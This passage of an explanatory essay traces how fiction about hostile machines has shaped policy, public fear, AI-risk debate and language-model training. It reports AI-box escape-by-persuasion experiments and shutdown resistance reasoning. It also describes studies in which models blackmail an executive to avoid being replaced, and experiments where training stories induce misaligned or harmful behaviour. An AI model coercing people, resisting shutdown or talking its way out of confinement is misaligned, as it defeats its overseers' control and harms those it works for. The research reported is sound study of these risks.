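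The best-documented effect of any of these films was on the US government. According to the Associated Press, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in the week it came out and asked military leaders how realistic it was. They concluded that it was not far-fetched, and early security measures for government computers followed. The film's young hacker was presumably what alarmed them, since such measures keep intruders out of a computer but don't limit what the computer itself may do. Fiction has also entered official documents. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Asimov's laws of robotics. Dihal finds this "slightly terrifying" because Asimov devised the laws as a storytelling device.

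### What audiences have in mind

It is harder to find out what the stories did to everyone else. One approach is to sort the stories themselves. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each with a fear attached:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
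| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil every desire | People having no more use for one another |
| Power over others | The machine turning on its owners |

Whether a story falls on the hopeful or the fearful side of a pair depends on whether humans keep control of the machine. *Colossus* closely fits the fourth row, since the President wants military dominance and gets an uprising. *Demon Seed* starts in the second row, with a house that does the chores, and ends in the fourth. The scheme describes what writers have imagined, not how many people believe it.

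In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) turned eight hopes and fears about AI into one-sentence scenarios and surveyed the British public about them. A market research company ran the survey online for the BBC and weighted the answers of 1,078 people to match the population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each scenario in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

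Some 44 per cent of respondents recognised the takeover scenario, 45 per cent were concerned about it and only 7 per cent were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely and 16 per cent unlikely. The figures were higher for a more ordinary worry, that people would rely too much on machines and lose their jobs and relationships to them. Fifty-five per cent recognised that scenario, 51 per cent were concerned about it and 35 per cent thought it likely.

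The sentence for "uprising" was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions neither rebellion nor harm. Somebody who had only read about a computer winning at chess might reasonably have said yes to it, so the 44 per cent were not all thinking of Skynet.

Before seeing the scenarios, 622 respondents explained AI in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. The other titles mentioned were *Star Trek*, *I, Robot* and *Star Wars*. Nobody named any of the four works discussed here. Cave and colleagues say that 14 answers are too few to support a conclusion, and people can get their idea of AI from a film without mentioning it.

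They also found that 48 per cent of men knew the takeover scenario, compared with 39 per cent of women, and suggest that this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. That is plausible, but they did not ask respondents what they read or watched. Poorer and less educated respondents knew the scenario less well, which media exposure alone does not easily explain, since British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*.

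The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for British print and online news about AI safety. It summarizes four workshops held with more than 150 experts between May 2017 and May 2018, so it is informed opinion more than measurement. Still, it usefully explains why fictional AI so often has a human shape. People take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human work, and filmmakers need bodies to film. Skynet is a defence network and can't be photographed, so picture editors use the robot instead.

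This also helps to explain how the older machines fared, since none of them looks human, though HAL at least has its lens. Studios reinforce the choice of humanlike machines because they prefer to finance films that resemble past successes. The Royal Society says that the *Terminator* series had been shaping the public's idea of AI since 1984, with a sixth film due in 2019.

Rodriguez (2017) reports in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that, in an earlier Royal Society survey, Britons were more afraid of AI in household devices and driverless cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. The automated house in Koontz's *Demon Seed* plays on the fear of AI in household devices. The survey gives no reason to think Koontz caused that fear, and a machine that can physically hurt someone at home is worrying even to people who haven't read fiction about one.

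No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people who watch or read more science fiction are more afraid of AI. Even a correlation would not show that the stories caused the fear, because worried people may seek out worrying films, and an interest in technology could lead someone to both science fiction and fear of AI. The fear is also older than these films. Atkinson, in *The Robots Are Coming*, quotes a 1953 article that described "a horde of mechanical men" invading civilisation, thirteen years before Jones published *Colossus*. Dihal, in a chapter quoted in Reviews in History, argues that tales of AI uprisings reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools", meaning accounts of slavery.

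Events in 2026 show that fear of AI can lead people to fiction about it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Twelve days later Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, a film segment on American public radio, told listeners that old films about killer AI "feel more real than ever". Keith Roysdon's *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), in CrimeReads, gives Coxon's warning as a reason to look back at *Colossus*. A survey taken that autumn might well have found that frightened people had recently watched *Colossus*, even though they were afraid before they watched it.

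An experiment could separate the two. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable design, although it studies wording, not fiction. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles and explainers. Both times, they also wrote a short description of a person talking to a chatbot, to test whether they had picked up the packet's wording about machines. Having some participants watch *Colossus* and others an unrelated thriller, instead of reading the packets, would test the film's effect directly, at least for the first few hours after viewing.

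### Counting good and bad decisions

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, measured how badly fictional machines behave in 824 works, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. They asked a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall the key moments, and describe what the machine did and what else it could have done. They did not read or watch the works themselves. The model's output yielded 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

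People then judged a small sample, and the researchers kept the 264 answers, from 51 questions, on which the judges agreed. By this standard, 21.2 per cent of the fictional machines' decisions were aligned with human values. A current language model chose acceptable answers 79.4 per cent of the time, or 95.8 per cent when given a list of rules derived from the stories.

The 21.2 per cent figure is less reliable than "824 works" suggests. Each question contains one decision by the fictional machine, so the figure rests on at most 51 decisions. The selection is also skewed, because stories need conflict and the model selected moral crises. For example, a ship's computer that runs the air supply properly for nine years would produce a question only about the day it stopped.

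The recollections contain errors too. Sermanet and colleagues admit that their question about Skynet gets its motive wrong. In the film, Skynet sees people as a threat to itself, but in the benchmark it reasons that a nuclear strike will preserve life on the planet. They argue that the error hardly matters for testing a model's judgement, which is reasonable, since an invented dilemma can be as hard as a remembered one. It matters more to anyone citing the figure as a fact about science fiction. The question about HAL also differs from the film. It makes secrecy HAL's highest duty, which owes more to Clarke's later explanation than to anything HAL says in Kubrick's film, and it leaves out the three sleeping astronauts.

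### Fame in 2026

The Associated Press published its list in July 2026, though the selection may be older, since it quotes as recent a remark that Cameron made in 2023. *The Terminator* comes first, as "perhaps the preeminent cinematic vision" of a world heading for AI rule, followed by *2001*. *WarGames* is fourth. The other seven are *WALL-E*, *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, *Blade Runner*, *Simone*, *Her*, *Interstellar* and *Ex Machina*. The list includes neither *Colossus* nor *Demon Seed*. Schotzger's Austrian list, from October, traces a line of ominous names from HAL and WOPR to Skynet but omits Colossus, which controlled missiles before WOPR or Skynet did.

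*Colossus* is now known mainly as a forgotten film. Fromentin (2026) describes it as forgotten in *Ce thriller SF oublié sur l'IA a failli revenir avec Will Smith*, an article about a remake that stalled after years of planning. Hill, in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic '70s Thriller*, treats it as an early classic about putting computers in charge. Roysdon, whose essay of 2 December has "forgotten" in its title, observes that people on social media in 2026 used Skynet when they wanted a comparison. Roysdon also points out a shot, a few seconds long, of a boy in the crowd wearing a T-shirt with the Colossus logo, a stylised eye that hardly anyone remembers.

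*Demon Seed* is more obscure still, despite the paperback's success in 1977. It tends to come up in scholarship on gender and computer voices, or as a comparison in writing about other films, such as Daily Dead's review of *Colossus*. Its premise is better known than its title, and viewers who have never heard of Proteus can still enjoy the *Simpsons* parody.

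## How writers on AI risk have cited and dismissed the stories

Two well-known objections to using such stories as evidence came from people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who studies threats to human survival, made one of them in 2002, when he described a "good-story bias". People learn about the future largely from novels, films and television, so disasters that make good stories seem more likely than they are. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch.

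Bostrom argued that correcting for this bias should shift belief from exciting disasters to boring ones without making the future look safer. It might even raise the total probability of disaster, because people had been dismissing the boring ones as far-fetched. The machines in these four stories do behave conveniently for a storyteller, who would have no plot if the machine killed everybody in the first minute. Colossus keeps Forbin to talk to, AM keeps five prisoners and Proteus keeps Susan.

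*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) objects more broadly to treating an event in a story as if it showed what would happen in reality. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, traces the term "fictional evidence" to a talk he gave in 2003. He complained that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They did not believe these stories, but they argued from them as if from the history of another planet. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. When someone cited a character in a Vinge novel to show that brain implants would not make people much cleverer, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character did not exist.

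Each detail added to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen, because it is one more thing that has to come true. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, but a novelist must choose one, even when no one could know which is right. For *Demon Seed* to happen, a machine would have to escape, choose a private house and want a child. Even if each step had a one-in-two chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have only a one-in-eight chance.

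Yudkowsky also put this in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so narrowing 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities to four takes 98 bits. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out one scenario without nearly all of the evidence needed to do so. The question also leaves out every kind of machine that no film has shown.

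A machine with almost any aim can pursue it better if it keeps running, gains resources and stops people from interfering. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because very different aims lead to the same means. Colossus, for example, wants to prevent war, and it can't do that if Forbin disarms it. Other stories can obscure this point by giving the machine human passions. AM hates people and Proteus lusts after Susan, so a viewer might conclude that a machine without such feelings would be harmless.

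### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep an AI confined. Some of those he argued with thought a dangerous AI would be safe in a sealed computer because its operators could refuse to release it. Yudkowsky replied that a superhuman mind would persuade them to let it out. In March and July 2002, he played the AI in a private text chat while a volunteer played the gatekeeper for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would win $10 the first time, and $20 the second, for keeping the AI in.

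Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. He then wrote down rules for future runs and said he had already followed them. The AI player could not offer real bribes or trick the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words, and a release counted only if it was voluntary. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he wrote that he had played three more times, after people offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won once, lost twice and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

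Three wins in five games are surprising, given that the gatekeeper only had to keep saying no. But Yudkowsky himself calls the results anecdotal, and the players agreed never to reveal what they said. He wanted secrecy so that onlookers couldn't insist they would have resisted his argument, but it also means nobody can check whether that argument would work on an engineer guarding a real machine.

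Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment doesn't cover the way Proteus escapes. Alex refuses to let Proteus out, but it escapes through a terminal he has forgotten. The rules deliberately exclude such lapses, although Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone.

### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

Sceptics have used the same films to argue that there is little to fear. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about killer robots for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His argument was about timing, and it has weakened as AI has improved. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more lasting argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science excerpted in *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker thinks people confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence helps a creature reach its goals, but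 it does not give it the goal of ruling others.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. He later told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that CoinGeek summarised, that the supposed threat came from science fiction and too many viewings of *The Terminator*. According to The Decoder, he also pointed out that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become its boss.

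These arguments work well against AM and Proteus. In the 1997 novel, Proteus infers that it can feel because it can think, and that it has needs because it can feel, which is the confusion Pinker describes. The arguments don't work against Colossus, because a machine with no survival instinct still has a reason to protect itself if surviving helps it do its job.

Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May 2026 LeCun called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were harming teenagers' mental health. In July, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, warned American policymakers against acting on "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). TechRadar also quotes him blaming twentieth-century stories for exaggerated ideas of the risk. Huang has a financial interest in the question because Nvidia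 sells the chips that AI companies need, though that doesn't make him wrong.

In October, Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026) that it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to expect AI systems to come alive, realise that people were exploiting them and wipe out humanity. This is a fair summary of *R.U.R.*, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to come alive or have a grievance. The linguist Emily Bender objects instead that current products have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, and that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm these products already do, as summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

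A claim is not false because it appeared in a film, and *Colossus* is not evidence either way about whether a computer will seize control. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, made this point in 2014 in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which Brookings recalls as an early public warning. They began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, and said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction could be a terrible mistake. Some people in the industry also think the films are useful. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that people should treat apocalyptic films as cautionary tales. Her advice is reasonable if a film is used only to raise a question, as *WarGames* did for Reagan.

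### The stories as illustrations

Russell's best-known example of a machine that resists being switched off is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. This directly counters LeCun's argument about evolution. HAL's claim that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise follows the same logic, but the film is a less clear example because HAL is also afraid.

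In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) classified failures, most of them real, by who suffers and how, how far people were to blame, how hard the failure was to prevent and when in a product's life it arose. They also applied the scheme to some fictional cases, including the film of *Colossus*. They coded its failure as both negligent and intentional, where "intentional" means that people deliberately caused the failure but meant no harm. They judged it preventable only with great difficulty and traced it to both the original concept and the machine's operation.

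Scott and Yampolskiy seem right to blame the concept of Colossus, since the Americans' worst decision was to make the handover permanent. They are too kind to the President in choosing "great difficulty", because he could have kept a way to switch the machine off. They also list mental, emotional, social and cultural harm from Colossus but no physical harm, although its missile destroys a Siberian town. They concede that some of their codes are subjective.

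Scott and Yampolskiy's comment on HAL is more useful. When a robot with a smiling face stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station, people joked about the parallel with *2001*. Scott and Yampolskiy thought the joke obscured the real danger of a computer failing where lives depend on it. They are less careful about confinement. They cite Yudkowsky's box experiment for the view that it may be impossible to confine a superintelligence, but the experiment consisted of a handful of secret chats, which cannot support that view.

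*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) uses the Hofstadter–Möbius loop, Clarke's diagnosis of HAL, as a hypothesis about real systems. Hryszko argues that companies train chatbots on a similar contradiction, rewarding a model both for pleasing its users and for suspecting that they may be trying to trick it. On this account, the model flatters people in normal conditions and coerces them when they threaten it.

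In the experiment, a model played Alex, an AI that manages a company's email. The emails revealed that the chief executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace Alex. Hryszko added one of three short passages to Alex's instructions. One gave neutral facts about the company, one said colleagues had trusted Alex for 18 months, and one said some staff doubted AI. Hryszko ran four models through each version 200 times, and another language model judged whether they used blackmail or other coercion.

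Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, used coercion often enough to allow a comparison. It did so in 41.5 per cent of the neutral runs, 19 per cent of the trusting ones and 37.5 per cent of the distrustful ones. The difference between the neutral and distrustful runs could easily be due to chance. None of the other three models exceeded 7.5 per cent in any version. In a second experiment, the trusting passage clearly helped Gemini only when it could first reason in a private scratchpad.

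The result is interesting, but it is weak evidence about HAL's problem because Hryszko never varied the orders. Alex had the same goal in every version, and the supposed contradiction was in earlier training, which the experiment did not change. The trusting passage also included a statement that nobody was testing Alex, which could have changed its behaviour for other reasons. Hryszko accepts that simpler explanations are possible but still concludes that Clarke was right. A closer test would compare a model ordered both to be open with users and to keep a secret from them with a model given only one of those orders.

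Yudkowsky's essay, Scott and Yampolskiy's classification and Hryszko's paper all mention *2001* or HAL, but none mentions *Demon Seed*. Among the AI researchers' writings discussed here, only Pynadath's joke advice to evil machines mentions it. The omission is understandable, since Proteus's wish for a child is the kind of human motive that writers on AI risk want readers to forget. Still, Alex's forgotten terminal illustrates a security failure better than anything in *The Terminator*.

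### The stories as training text

Since 2025, researchers have also asked whether such stories affect AI systems themselves. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a vast body of text that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant. But when it is told that it is an AI, its predictions about what an AI would do may still reflect that earlier text.

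An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its makers did not intend and would reject. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the hypothesis that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AIs behaving badly. The worry extends beyond fiction to the detailed accounts that safety researchers publish of how an AI might deceive people.

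Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus added documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Other language models wrote these documents, which included science fiction and film summaries but also imitation research papers, news reports and textbook chapters.

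Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. Some questions were based on articles, and the added documents covered similar situations. The researchers held back the questions based on textbooks to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

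| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Held-out questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions, while the small effect of bad examples did not carry over. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent does not mean that the model went from aligned to misaligned. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

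The filtered model is better evidence that existing text does harm, but it can't show that fiction is responsible. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI as well as fiction about hostile machines such as HAL. Isolating the effect of the stories would require training a model on data with only the stories removed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame science fiction more directly. They work at Anthropic, which had found in 2025 that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes used blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Hryszko's email scenario comes from that research. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that gaps in safety training were mostly responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted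 mainly of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests it had to act on its own with software tools.

The researchers think that in this unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

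They then trained models on new stories in which AIs behave admirably, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Together, the stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the models had not simply memorised the right answer to the test.

This supports the hypothesis, because changing what a model had read about AIs changed how it behaved. It does not prove that old science fiction caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also greatly reduced misbehaviour with a set of chats in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. They never retrained a model without the old stories. Blackmail over an affair is also not a typical crime for a fictional computer. Human characters in novels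 often commit it, but none of the four machines discussed here does.

Stories about people may matter as well. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9 per cent.

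The researchers also tested which characters the assistant copies. In one set of stories, helpful characters responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees, and dismissive characters by talking about crows. The assistant mostly copied the talk about bees. When the researchers instructed a model to be unhelpful, it copied the unhelpful characters more. A model takes more from characters who resemble the one it is playing, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

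If the same is true of fictional machines in pretraining, AM, which is openly hateful, should have little influence on a polite chatbot. HAL would be more worrying, because it is courteous, competent and helpful until it starts killing the crew. This is only a guess, since the experiments included no fictional AIs and did not involve pretraining. If it is right, removing killer robots from the training text would not be enough, because a model could learn the same behaviour from a charming human poisoner.
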